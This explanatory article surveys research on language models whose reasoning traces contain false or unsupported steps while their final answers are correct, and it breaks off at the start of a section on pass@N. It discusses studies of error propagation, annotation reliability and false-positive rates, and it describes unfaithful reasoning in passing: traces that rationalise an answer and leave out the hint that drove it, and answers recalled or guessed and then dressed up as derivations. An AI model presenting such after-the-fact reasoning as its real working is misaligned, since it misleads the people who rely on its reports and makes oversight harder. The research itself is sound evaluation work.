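# Hallucinated Intermediate Steps Behind Correct Answers in Language Models

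## What is a hallucinated intermediate step?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out a line of reasoning before they give an answer. A hallucinated intermediate step is a false or unsupported statement in that reasoning. A model can make such a statement and still reach the correct answer, so a reader who looks only at the answer will miss it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LogiNumSynth*, give a small case. Their program generates logic puzzles about invented people with invented attributes. It also generates the chain of steps that solves each puzzle, so anyone can compare a model's working with the right working line by line. One of the puzzles takes five steps. The fourth is the sum 4 × 6475 − 67 − (−80), which comes to 25,913. The model wrote 26,047. (Adding the 67 instead of subtracting it gives exactly 26,047, so a lost minus sign is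 the likely cause.) The fifth step puts that number into a formula that takes the smaller of two values:

min(88 × 26,047 − 96, −69) = −69

The first value is 2,292,040 with the model's number and 2,280,248 with the right one. Both are far above −69, so the minimum is −69 either way and the model's final answer was correct. Any whole number from 1 upwards would have given the same answer. Liu and colleagues gave the answer full marks and the process a score of 0.6, which fits three good steps out of five, since the fourth is wrong and the fifth depends on it.

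### Where the steps come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Everything the model has already written is therefore part of its input, so a wrong number in step four is still there when the model writes step five.

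Chain-of-thought prompting, a technique from 2022, means asking a model to write out its working before it answers, which tends to improve results on problems that take several steps. Developers train reasoning models to produce long working and to go back over earlier steps. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early example. The text between the question and the final answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain, and an intermediate step is one claim, calculation or inference within it.

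The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) told their models to number the steps and put one logical operation in each. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) treat every sentence as a step. The same reasoning can therefore have ten steps in one study and thirty in another, which affects any count of errors per step.

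### What counts as a hallucination

In the strict sense, a hallucination is made-up or unsupported content that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a nonexistent article. By that standard, 26,047 hardly qualifies, because it is an arithmetic error.

Many papers on reasoning use "hallucination" more broadly. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies "reasoning hallucination" to incorrect deductions, fabricated or unjustified steps, contradictions and misused premises in text that looks logical. This definition covers the botched sum. "Step error" is a more neutral name for a step that is false or does not follow, whatever the cause.

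Neither sense implies that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes cases where a model gets a fact wrong in the middle of a chain but right when asked for it without the preceding steps. So a correct answer to the isolated question is poor evidence that the model got the fact right in the chain.

The broad sense covers errors that need quite different checks. One such error is fabrication. *An Analysis of Architectural Impact on LLM-based Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2025), which deals with puzzles made of rows of shapes, gives the example of a model that invents a "size decreasing" rule for a row in which no size changes. A reader has to go back to the puzzle to catch this. The paper uses "semantic hallucination" only for invented patterns of this kind, not for misread numbers, such as 0.3 for a shape whose size is 0.6. It also notes that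 the answer may be right by coincidence even though the justification has no basis in the data.

An arithmetic slip is easier to find. In the min() puzzle, the inputs to the fourth step were right, so redoing the sum reveals the error.

An invalid inference can pass both of those checks. On another of Liu and colleagues' puzzles, DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from 2025, correctly gave −3197 as the sum of two numbers but cited an irrelevant fact as the basis for the step. Looking up each claim separately would not reveal this error. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents in industrial workflows, calls it a logical hallucination: reasoning that does not follow from its premises, even when the premises are correct.

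The definitions disagree about omitted justification. In another puzzle, a rule depended on four facts, and the model listed only three before giving the right value, 52. Liu and colleagues mark that as an error in the process. Yeadon and colleagues would probably accept it, because under their rules incomplete support does not make a plausible claim false. If the trace skips a derivation and the next step is wrong, that next step still counts as an error. *Beyond Final Answers* is stricter than either. Its definition requires the available material to contain or imply every claim, so a lucky guess counts as a hallucination even if it is true. It also has a procedural category for steps that an agent skips, reorders or invents, including a claim to have completed a step that appears nowhere in the trace. That strictness makes sense in an industrial workflow, where a skipped inspection is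 a problem even if the machine turns out to be fine, but many textbook proofs in mathematics would fail the same standard because they leave out steps.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, makes similar distinctions. It records unsupported premises separately from invalid inferences, and also records whether later steps reuse the faulty material. These distinctions are useful for thinking about errors, but it is less clear that people can apply them consistently. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues on physics problems, annotators assigned each error a type, and two of the available categories accounted for 74.5% of 98 judgements. The researchers dropped the question from the main study. This was a single small pilot, but it is a reason to be careful with tables that split step errors into many fine types.

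### Right and wrong answers, sound and unsound steps

A solution's answer and steps can each be good or bad, which gives four combinations. Yeadon and colleagues labelled answers and steps separately for 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all frontier models at the time, wrote the solutions. The counts are in brackets.

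| | No step error | At least one step error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Sound solution (130) | False-positive solution: a hallucinated step, in the broad sense, behind a correct answer (24) |
| Wrong answer | Usually a fault in the question or the marking (0) | Ordinary failure (83) |

A false-positive solution is called that because a test that checks only the answer passes it. The min() trace is an example. The researchers inserted no errors, so all 24 false positives in the table come from mistakes the models made on their own.

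A response can fall in the bottom left cell, with every step true and following from the last, because "wrong" here means that the answer disagrees with the reference answer, which may itself be mistaken. Yeadon and colleagues looked closely at 99 questions and judged the supplied reference answer to be incorrect or physically defective in 16 of them. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, needed a value for the maximum number of load cycles; the reference answer assumed ten million, although one million is just as standard. A model that chose one million would lose the mark despite sound reasoning. The researchers corrected or removed questions like these before the main analysis, which is part of the reason their cell is empty. The cell may well contain some responses on a benchmark that nobody has cleaned.

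### Valid, faithful, influential

A step error is a defect in the text. It takes separate evidence to show that the model thought something false, or that the error influenced the answer.

Validity, faithfulness and causal influence are different properties. A trace is valid if its steps are true and each follows from what came before, which a reader who knows the subject can judge from the text alone. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation the model used to produce the answer. A step causally influences the answer if replacing it with some other step would have changed the answer.

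Suppose a competition problem and its answer appear many times in a model's training data. Given the problem again, the model writes a valid derivation and then that answer. If the answer came from memory, the derivation is not faithful. If someone replaces a line of the derivation with nonsense and the model still gives the same answer, that line had no influence on the answer.

The min() trace, by contrast, could be faithful but invalid. If the model did work as its text suggests, carrying 26,047 forward and comparing the result with −69, then the trace accurately records a computation that contains a mistake. The mistake didn't change the answer, because the correct number also leads to −69. Liu and colleagues compared only texts, so nobody knows whether the trace was faithful.

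A trace can also influence the answer without being faithful. For example, a multiple-choice question might include a remark that a professor favours option B, which makes the model more likely to choose B. The model then writes a plausible argument for B without mentioning the professor, and takes its answer from the argument's conclusion. Editing the argument would change the answer, but the argument is unfaithful because it omits the remark that led the model to B.

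Checking intermediate steps can find errors in them, but it cannot rule out rationalisation after the fact, because every line of a rationalisation may be valid. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* recommends evaluating the steps to ensure genuine reasoning rather than rationalisation, but this evaluation has the same limit. Yu and colleagues separately record whether the trace and the answer agree, but their agreement is weak evidence about the computation behind either.

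### False sentences in good reasoning

Finding the error in 26,047 takes a calculator. Other steps are harder to judge, because perfectly good reasoning can contain false sentences.

Proof by contradiction is the clearest example. To show that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, the writer assumes that it equals a fraction p/q in lowest terms, then derives that p and q are both even, which contradicts "lowest terms". The assumption is false, and the lines that follow describe two numbers that do not exist. An annotator who judged each sentence on its own would mark most of a correct proof as wrong. The proof is correct because the writer supposes the false statement without asserting it.

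Discarded attempts raise a similar problem. A model may try using conservation of energy, find that it is not enough to answer the question, and switch to another method. The discarded attempt does not contribute to the answer, but it need not contain any false statements.

Mistakes that the model later corrects are harder to classify. If a trace states that 91 is prime and two lines later factors it into 7 × 13, the final argument may be sound even though the trace includes a false statement. Whether the trace "contains an error" depends on whether one judges only the final argument or everything the model wrote.

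Yeadon and colleagues settle these cases by having the annotator mark the first false step, which is the earliest numbered step where the model commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or its own earlier reasoning. Exploration is not an error unless it includes a false claim. A model can apply conservation of energy correctly and then drop it without error, but if it applies the principle incorrectly, that step is an error even if the model drops the approach straight afterwards. The claim that 91 is prime counts despite the later correction. An irrelevant remark counts only if it is false. The rules do not mention proof by contradiction, but since they depend on what the model asserts, an assumption labelled as an assumption should not count as an error.

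The first false step is not always the one that most affects the answer. In the example given to the human annotators, a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R, and the later steps keep that value. Step 7 makes a separate mistake about a relative displacement, which determines the numerical answer. The correct label is still step 2. Yeadon and colleagues chose this rule because naming the step most responsible for the answer would require a second judgement about cause and effect, which they considered less reliable.

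Even identifying the first wrong step is difficult. In the pilot, six annotators worked through 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly which step contained the first error. Allowing a difference of one step raised that to 64%. In their discussions, the annotators disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning. A claim that a solution contains an error is therefore considerably more reliable than a claim about which step contains it.

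The rule also affects the count of false-positive solutions. In eight of the 24, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model explicitly repaired it before the conclusion. A rule that ignored such errors would lower the count to 16.

### Labels that can change back

Lu and colleagues define their terms for a different purpose, building a detector that tracks a model's internal activity as it reasons. They give every step two labels. The step-level label records whether the step introduces incorrect or unsupported information. The prefix-level label covers all the steps up to and including that one, and records whether the reasoning as a whole has entered a hallucinated state, meaning roughly that incorrect or poorly supported material has come to dominate it.

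The step-level label is close to the approach of Yeadon and colleagues, with two differences. It applies to every step, so it marks later errors as well as the first. It also covers steps that are merely unsupported, so it can flag a gap in justification that the first-false-step rule would miss.

The prefix-level label, by contrast, can switch back to clean. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had the verdict on the final answer when it assigned the labels. Lu and colleagues required the last prefix-level label to be clean if the answer is correct and hallucinated if it is wrong, and they discarded any trace that broke this rule. They also set rules for label changes within a trace. A return to clean is a valid recovery only if the current step is free of error, and a switch to hallucinated requires an error at the current step. They also discarded traces that violated these rules after a long run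 in one state, typically five steps or more.

The first-false-step rule permanently marks the min() trace as having an error at step four, and the step-level label marks that step too. The prefix-level label may switch to hallucinated there or stay clean, since one isolated error doesn't have to make the whole state hallucinated. The label has to be clean by step five, because −69 is the correct answer. If it did switch, the trace now shows a recovery, even though the model never corrected anything and the wrong number only stopped affecting the result.

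To catch this kind of case, Lu and colleagues had human experts review 5% of the filtered data and check, among other things, that a recovery involved a real correction rather than a lucky guess. The automatic rules that cleaned the rest include no such check. That may be acceptable for a detector meant to raise an alarm partway through, but not for finding false-positive solutions, because the final prefix-level label only reflects whether the answer was right. Only the step-level labels can reveal an error behind a correct answer.

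## How can a wrong step leave the final answer right?

A wrong step changes the final answer only if later steps use it and the error affects their final result. A model may drop the wrong result, correct it, or mention it only in passing. It may also use the wrong result in a calculation that would have given the same answer with the right one. Sometimes the model gets the answer by guessing or from memory, so it never needed the steps.

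### Errors that drop out of the argument

Suppose a model is finding the area of a triangle with sides 5, 5 and 6. It starts with the height above the longest side and writes √(25 − 9) = 5 instead of 4. Before using that number, it switches to Heron's formula, which needs only the lengths of the sides. Half the perimeter is 8, and √(8 × 3 × 3 × 2) = 12, which is the right area. The wrong height is still in the trace, but no later step uses it.

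Sometimes the model fixes the error. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the steps in a trace connect, includes an example from chemistry. The model puts the mass of an ethoxy group (OCH₂CH₃) at 31, then recalculates and gets the correct value, 45.

A model can also correct a mistake much later in its solution. In one physics problem that Yeadon and colleagues used, the model had to find the largest possible Choi rank of a certain quantum process. The Choi rank is the number of separate operations needed to describe the process. The model stated that one component had rank one. Several steps later it worked out the relevant matrix, found that the rank was d, the dimension of the system, and went on to the correct answer.

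When researchers plant an error in a reasoning trace and let the model continue, the model sometimes corrects for it and reaches the right answer without mentioning the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) calls this silent bypass, and *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls it hidden self-correction.

An error can also occur in a side remark. In another of Yeadon and colleagues' problems, the task is to find the amplitude of a wave after it passes through a slab of material whose properties change over time. The model described the transmitted wave as having a fixed wavenumber (number of crests per unit length), but the boundary of the slab fixes the frequency instead. The mistake affects the wave's phase (where the crests fall) but not its amplitude, which is all the problem required.

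### Errors that the question tolerates

In other cases the model does use the wrong result to compute the answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of a solution that finds x = −5 when the right value is 5. The final answer is |x|, the size of x without its sign, so it is 5 either way. The min() puzzle worked the same way, since any positive number in place of 26,047 would have given −69. Rounding, counting how many values fall below a limit, and choosing among four options can also hide an error, because many inputs lead to the same output.

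Two errors can also cancel. In a problem from theoretical physics, a model had to combine two similar sums. Its formula for each sum contained an extra factor, the Jacobi symbol (2/n), which is either 1 or −1 when n is odd. The solution multiplied the two results, and (2/n)² is 1 in both cases, so the final expression was correct. With three sums, one extra factor would have remained and made the sign wrong for many values of n.

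A wrong method can give the right answer even when no second error cancels the first. Mang and colleagues give the example of a model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The answer is correct only because 16/64 is one of the few fractions for which this works.

### Answers that the steps did not produce

The last route starts from the answer. A model guesses or remembers it, and the written steps lead up to it without supporting it.

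One of Mang and colleagues' problems asks for all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a complicated equation. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that the researchers had trained with a reward for correct final answers only, first tried two pairs that failed. It then tried f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without explaining where this pair came from, and checked that it worked for n = 1. To show that no other pair works, the model needed the result of applying f twice to n, which is n, but it wrote n². This mistake turned the equation into n² + 1 = n + 1, which is false for every n above 1 and would therefore rule out the model's own answer. The model still concluded, correctly, that f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 was the only solution.

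Mang and colleagues call a sudden jump to a correct result a "Miracle Step". To find out where these jumps come from, they made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers to each problem. These included the correct answer for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems where the model had produced a Miracle Step and 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solution.

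On AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a list of 64 random numbers would contain the right answer about 6% of the time, so the model clearly has some access to answers without written reasoning. Mang and colleagues think memorisation during training is a significant part of the explanation, but the evidence for memory in particular is weaker. They found only 21 Miracle Steps, so the gap between 83% and 63% is uncertain. And for a problem whose answer is 809, the model's list also includes 807, 808 and 810, which looks at least as much like a rough estimate as a memory.

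Other solutions look more like guesses. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an AIME problem that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered correctly with no intermediate calculation. In another case, a model assumed without giving a reason that f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(½) = −1, and got the right answer from these values.

### Following errors through a trace

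These examples show that each route exists, but not how common it is. Measuring that requires working out which steps the final answer depends on, and a long trace can contain hundreds of steps.

Lee and colleagues did this by turning traces into graphs. They tested five open-weight models: three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) and two non-reasoning models (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3). Each model answered 252 questions, which produced 1,260 traces with about 248,000 steps in total. The questions were 30 AIME problems, 198 multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, and 24 debating motions. The results on errors come from the mathematics and science questions.

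The method first cuts the trace into small pieces, usually sentences. It splits a sentence that serves two purposes, such as "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." It then labels each piece by its role, such as fact, reasoning, plan, assumption or conclusion. Finally, it goes through the pieces one at a time and looks for the earlier pieces that each one relies on. It draws an arrow from each of these to the current piece and labels the arrow with the relationship. For example, an "infer" arrow runs from a premise to its result, and an "attack" arrow runs from a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it.

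Anyone can then trace an answer back through its premises. In the triangle example, the area of 12 depends on the half-perimeter and the sides. The wrong height is not among its premises, so it counts as unused.

Google's Gemini language models did most of this labelling. They split the traces into pieces, labelled each piece and drew the arrows. A Gemini model also judged whether each reasoning step was correct, using only the pieces up to two arrows back. The table gives the results.

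| Model | Questions | Step errors | Unused | Fed a correct answer | Fed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B | AIME | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| QwQ-32B | GPQA | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | GPQA | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
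| Qwen2.5-32B (not a reasoning model) | AIME | 83 | 33.7% | 3.6% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | AIME | 200 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (not a reasoning model) | GPQA | 438 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | GPQA | 405 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

For the three reasoning models, Lee and colleagues report that 79.6% of erroneous steps never connect to the final answer, 6.0% connect to a correct answer and 14.4% connect to a wrong one. These figures match a simple average of the first six rows, which gives GPT-oss-120B's 61 errors on AIME as much weight as QwQ-32B's 3,398 on GPQA. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives shares of 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%, respectively. Of the 1,403 pooled errors that connect to an answer, 489 (about 35%) connect to a correct one.

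The shares are proportions of steps, so we cannot infer from them how many correct answers come from traces that contain an error. A trace can contain an error that no later step uses and still end in a wrong answer for some other reason.

The two models without reasoning training mostly have fewer unused errors. They write shorter solutions, with less room to try an approach and abandon it. DeepSeek-V3 on AIME is an exception, at 90%.

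The format of the question also seems to matter. When an error by Qwen2.5-32B fed into its answer on AIME, the answer was still correct in 3 of 55 cases. On GPQA, it was correct in 102 of 267. Lee and colleagues attribute the high rates on GPQA to its multiple-choice format, since a model can get the structure of a molecule slightly wrong and still pick the right option. GPT-oss-120B and DeepSeek-V3 show the same pattern. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 show no clear difference between the two benchmarks, although their AIME figures are based on about 25 errors each.

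To see why errors went unused, the researchers examined 30 of them by hand. In 40% of cases the model had switched to a different strategy, and in 33% it had corrected the step soon afterwards. Another 10% followed from an assumption that the model later rejected. Some of these may not be errors, since a proof by contradiction needs a false assumption. About 7% were irrelevant facts. In the remaining 10%, the automatic labelling had missed an arrow, and the error had in fact been used.

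### How reliable the graphs are

Human annotators agreed closely on how to draw the graphs. Pairs of annotators independently labelled 31 traces, and their agreement was 0.89 for the roles and 0.92 for the arrows, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The automatic labels are less reliable. Lee and colleagues compared the automatic arrows with the human ones using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses arrows or adds wrong ones. The best Gemini model scored 0.65. The score rose to 0.87 on a different set of traces, where a person started from the model's graph and corrected it. This test is easier because people tend to leave a plausible arrow alone. A smaller Gemini model did all the labelling for 289 traces because the larger one kept failing to return a result.

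The error labels are imperfect too. When the researchers reviewed 153 steps that Gemini had marked as wrong, 61% were clearly wrong, 19% were somewhat wrong and 20% were fine. The researchers could not tell from this review how many errors Gemini had missed.

The finding that most errors go unused holds up reasonably well. Even if a tenth of the unused errors had a missing arrow, as in the hand-checked sample, the unused share would fall only from 79.6% to about 72%. Lee and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 redo the graphs for DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, which changed the unused share only from 89.3% to 89.7%.

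The split among the remaining errors is much less stable. With Gemini's graphs, 3.7% of errors in those traces fed a correct answer and 7.0% fed a wrong one. With GPT-5.1's graphs, the figures were 9.2% and 1.1%. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.1 misses more arrows, which may explain part of the difference. Because the split varies this much between labellers, the headline figures of 6.0% and 14.4% could also be quite different with another one.

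Even perfect labelling would not settle whether a trace is faithful, since the arrows only record how the text presents its argument.

### What happens when a model corrects itself

In the graphs, Lee and colleagues also found about 19 "local verifications" per trace, which are checks made in the middle of the reasoning, soon after the step in question. They found only about 6 checks of a finished answer per trace. Earlier research that they cite found that checks of a finished answer mostly end by repeating it, whether or not it is right.

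Local checks seem to help more. When the model explicitly corrected itself, Gemini rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements correct. The replacements contributed to a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the originals.

A correction is weak evidence that the first version was wrong. Almost two thirds of the steps that the models overturned were right to begin with, according to Gemini, and 16% of the replacements were wrong. The comparison also has no control group in which the models were prevented from checking themselves, which would test whether their answers got worse.

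The models' comments on their own steps follow a similar pattern. In the three reasoning models, 78% of the steps that drew a positive comment were correct, compared with 66% for uncertain comments and 46% for negative ones. A remark like "this seems wrong" is therefore a sign of an error, but an unreliable one.

### The errors behind 24 correct answers

Yeadon and colleagues instead started with correct answers, found the ones whose reasoning contained a wrong step, and examined what that step did. Their main aim was to test whether other language models could spot these errors.

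They chose their 79 questions from 228 in physics and related fields in Humanity's Last Exam. They removed questions with images and those a model could answer by recalling a single fact. They also removed multiple-choice questions to make lucky guesses less likely.

Physicists and two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, independently labelled the three models' solutions. The physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and the language models labelled all of them through a structured debate. Claude proposed a label, GPT-5.5 criticised it and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also gave a separate verdict, and Claude then made the final decision. The lead author settled disagreements between the physicists and the two annotating models without seeing which side had proposed which label.

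When both groups labelled a solution, they agreed 96% of the time on whether the answer was correct and 79% on whether the solution contained an error. When both named a wrong step, they picked the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% by chance. The lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a wrong step, so the labels for these solutions depend heavily on one person's judgement.

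The labelling has two other weaknesses. GPT-5.5 wrote a third of the solutions and also helped label them, so it was partly marking its own work. The labellers also had access to the reference answers, which the researchers acknowledge could make it easier to miss a subtle error in a solution that ends correctly. The true number may therefore be higher than 24.

The Choi rank error is one of the 8 that the model repaired or made while exploring. In 7 more solutions, the error was in a supplementary claim, like the one about the wavenumber. Another 7 had numerical or algebraic slips, including the pair of Jacobi symbols, that did not affect the requested result. The written argument for the answer depended on the error in only 2 solutions.

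The first error in a step that the answer depended on came in a question about a violin mute, a small weight that clips onto the instrument's bridge. The question asked which group of parameters in a model of the violin the mute would change, and whether the last parameter in the group would go up or down. The relevant group was (μ, a₂, f₂), where f₂ is a resonance frequency. The language model argued instead that the amplitude a₂ would decrease, and answered "down". This was correct because the extra mass also lowers f₂, just as a heavier weight bounces more slowly on a spring. The researchers had excluded multiple-choice questions, but this part of the answer still had only two options.

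The second came from a question about theories with extra dimensions of space. These theories predict series of particles, called Kaluza-Klein states, whose masses depend on the eigenvalues of an equation, the values for which the equation has a suitable solution. The task was to count the eigenvalues below 14 for one type of particle. There are three: zero, about 11.79 and about 11.85.

The model argued from a symmetry that every nonzero eigenvalue must occur exactly twice. It also used a wrong frequency. It counted zero and one pair of equal eigenvalues, which makes three. The two values in the pair actually differ, but both are below the question's limit of 14, so the count was right. If the limit had been 11.82, the correct count would have been two, but the model's argument could only have given one or three because it treated the two values as equal.

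This looks a lot like the slips that didn't affect the answer, since a wrong value in the min() puzzle also fell on the right side of a limit. The cases differ when someone corrects the mistake. With the right Jacobi symbol in each sum, the rest of that derivation still works and gives the same answer. But without the claim about identical pairs, the Kaluza-Klein solution has no reason to count two eigenvalues below 14, and the violin solution is likewise left with no argument about f₂.

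Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Yeadon and colleagues present them only as illustrations.

### Comparing the two sets of results

Both studies suggest that most wrong steps of the kind they examined contribute little to the argument for the final answer. Lee and colleagues found that about four fifths of errors in reasoning models went unused. In Yeadon and colleagues' data, 15 of the 24 errors were repaired, exploratory or supplementary, and most of those would probably also count as unused in a graph. The other 9 would probably count as errors that contributed to a correct answer.

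The two proportions measure different things, though. Lee and colleagues counted every error that Gemini flagged, including those in traces that ended in a wrong answer. Yeadon and colleagues looked only at correct answers and classified only the first error in each solution. If the model repaired its first error but made a more serious one later, their count of load-bearing errors would miss the later one.

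The studies also examined different texts. Lee and colleagues studied long traces from open-weight models, where abandoned attempts are common. Yeadon and colleagues used newer models and asked for numbered steps. This format leaves less room for dead ends, but a third of the errors still came from exploration or were later repaired.

The graphs distinguish errors that lead to correct answers from errors that lead to wrong ones, but they put a harmless slip in the same category as an argument that fails completely. Yeadon and colleagues separate those two, which matters to a reader who wants to know whether the solution justifies its answer. However, their classification does not cover errors that lead to wrong answers.

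Neither study is designed to catch an argument that is merely incomplete. Mang and colleagues included such cases when they classified the flaws behind correct answers from their small model, and got a very different breakdown. Of 131 flaws, only 15 were errors that made no difference to the answer. In the largest group, with 34, the model performed an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In another 21, the model tested a few cases and declared a rule true for all numbers. The rules were true, and Yeadon and colleagues do not count a missing justification as an error, so they would probably have judged many of these solutions sound.

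## How often do correct answers come with wrong steps?

Published rates range from less than 1% of correct answers to more than half. Researchers count different things, and they test models on questions that vary widely in difficulty.

### What the percentage counts

The rate of wrong steps behind correct answers depends on whether one counts steps, solutions or problems. Researchers usually count solutions, dividing the number of correct answers with at least one wrong step by the total number of correct answers. Suppose a model writes 100 correct solutions of ten steps each, and 20 of them contain exactly one wrong step. Then 20% of its solutions are flawed, but only 2% of its steps are wrong. If the model solves each problem correctly five times, with the same 20% chance of a flaw each time, about 67% of the problems (1 − 0.8⁵) will have at least one flawed solution.

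The rate also depends on which errors count. Of the 154 correct physics solutions in Yeadon and colleagues' study, 24 (16%) were false positives. The rate would be 10% without the repaired and exploratory errors, and 1% if only load-bearing errors counted.

Other researchers define flawed solutions differently. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues let annotators disregard minor errors that do not affect the answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on training models with rewards for their steps, uses a much stricter rule that could fail a solution for one such error. It instructs a language model to mark a solution with a correct answer as flawed if any earlier step is invalid or unsupported, and it counts guesses and skipped steps as flaws.

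### Why harder questions produce more false positives

Let v be the chance that a model reasons validly on a question, and g the chance that invalid reasoning still lands on the right answer. Assume that valid reasoning always succeeds. Of all attempts, a share v is then valid and correct, and a share (1 − v)g is invalid and correct. The proportion of correct answers that have invalid reasoning is therefore

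(1 − v)g / (v + (1 − v)g)

If 60% of attempts use valid reasoning (v = 0.6) and 25% of invalid attempts still reach the right answer (g = 0.25), then out of 100 attempts, 60 are valid and 10 of the other 40 reach the right answer. So 10 of the 70 correct answers (14%) are false positives. If the questions get harder and v drops to 0.2 while g stays the same, 20 attempts are valid and 20 of the other 80 reach the right answer. Now 20 of the 40 correct answers (50%) are false positives. The share rises because fewer attempts are valid, not because invalid reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

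A sound solution is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. The formula assumes that valid reasoning always succeeds, so it slightly overestimates the number of sound solutions among the correct answers and slightly underestimates the proportion of false positives.

The value of g is usually higher than the chance of a lucky guess, which is 1 in 4 on a question with four options and 1 in 1,000 on an AIME problem, because many errors don't change the final answer. In Yeadon and colleagues' data, which included no multiple-choice questions, 24 of the 107 solutions with an error still had the right answer, so g was about 0.22.

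A stricter definition of an error reclassifies some solutions with correct answers as invalid. This lowers v and raises g, and both changes increase the proportion of false positives. The effect of difficulty is less straightforward, because a hard question may have an answer that is difficult to reach by accident, such as a long algebraic expression, so g may fall along with v. The proportion then rises only if v falls fast enough to outweigh the fall in g.

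### Competition mathematics

The proportion of correct answers with wrong steps seems to rise with difficulty. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions from twelve open-weight Qwen and Llama models. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the earliest wrong step in each. The table shows what they found in solutions with correct answers.

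| Benchmark | Level | Correct answers | With a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | High-school competitions | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

All the models had higher rates on the harder benchmarks, and no model was much worse than the rest. The formula can reproduce this pattern with luck (g) fixed at 0.25. It gives the GSM8K figure when v is about 0.87 and the Omni-MATH figure when v is about 0.19.

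The experts found the work hard, even with reference solutions. Three of them had to agree on the first wrong step, or agree that there was none. If the first three disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then, if needed, a fifth. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the clean solutions that stayed in the dataset, but on only 48% of the flawed ones (including those with wrong answers). Flawed solutions were probably also more likely to be discarded, because experts can agree that a solution has an error but disagree about where it starts. The true shares may therefore be somewhat higher.

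Zheng and colleagues also counted missing conditions and justifications as errors when they affected the solution's validity. Some of the 259 flawed solutions on Omni-MATH may therefore contain gaps but no false statements.

Wang and colleagues' study came out in February 2025 and also covers models from 2024: three general-purpose Llama models and three Qwen models specialised in mathematics. The researchers used 90 AIME problems and samples of 100 problems each from MATH and Omni-MATH. Each model wrote many solutions to a problem, and a reward model, which scores solutions, helped to select one. Human annotators then checked the selected solutions that had the right answer for four kinds of error:

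- a jump in reasoning, where the solution leaves out essential steps
- a logical error, such as an unjustified assumption or a misapplied theorem
- a calculation error
- a conceptual error, such as misreading the problem

The study's example of a calculation error shows how hard it is to apply the rule about minor slips. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It gave the sum as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847. The whole-number part is 3 either way, so the error did not affect the answer, yet it counts as a false positive.

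For Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, the largest of the mathematical models, the false-positive rate rose with the difficulty of the benchmark, as it did in ProcessBench. Larger models did not always have lower rates. On AIME, the mathematical model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is more than forty times larger. Wang and colleagues attributed this to skipped steps and logical errors in the Llama model's solutions.

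### One success in many attempts

The choice of score can make the problem worse. Pass@N, a common measure of a model's capability, counts a question as solved if any of the model's N attempts has the right answer.

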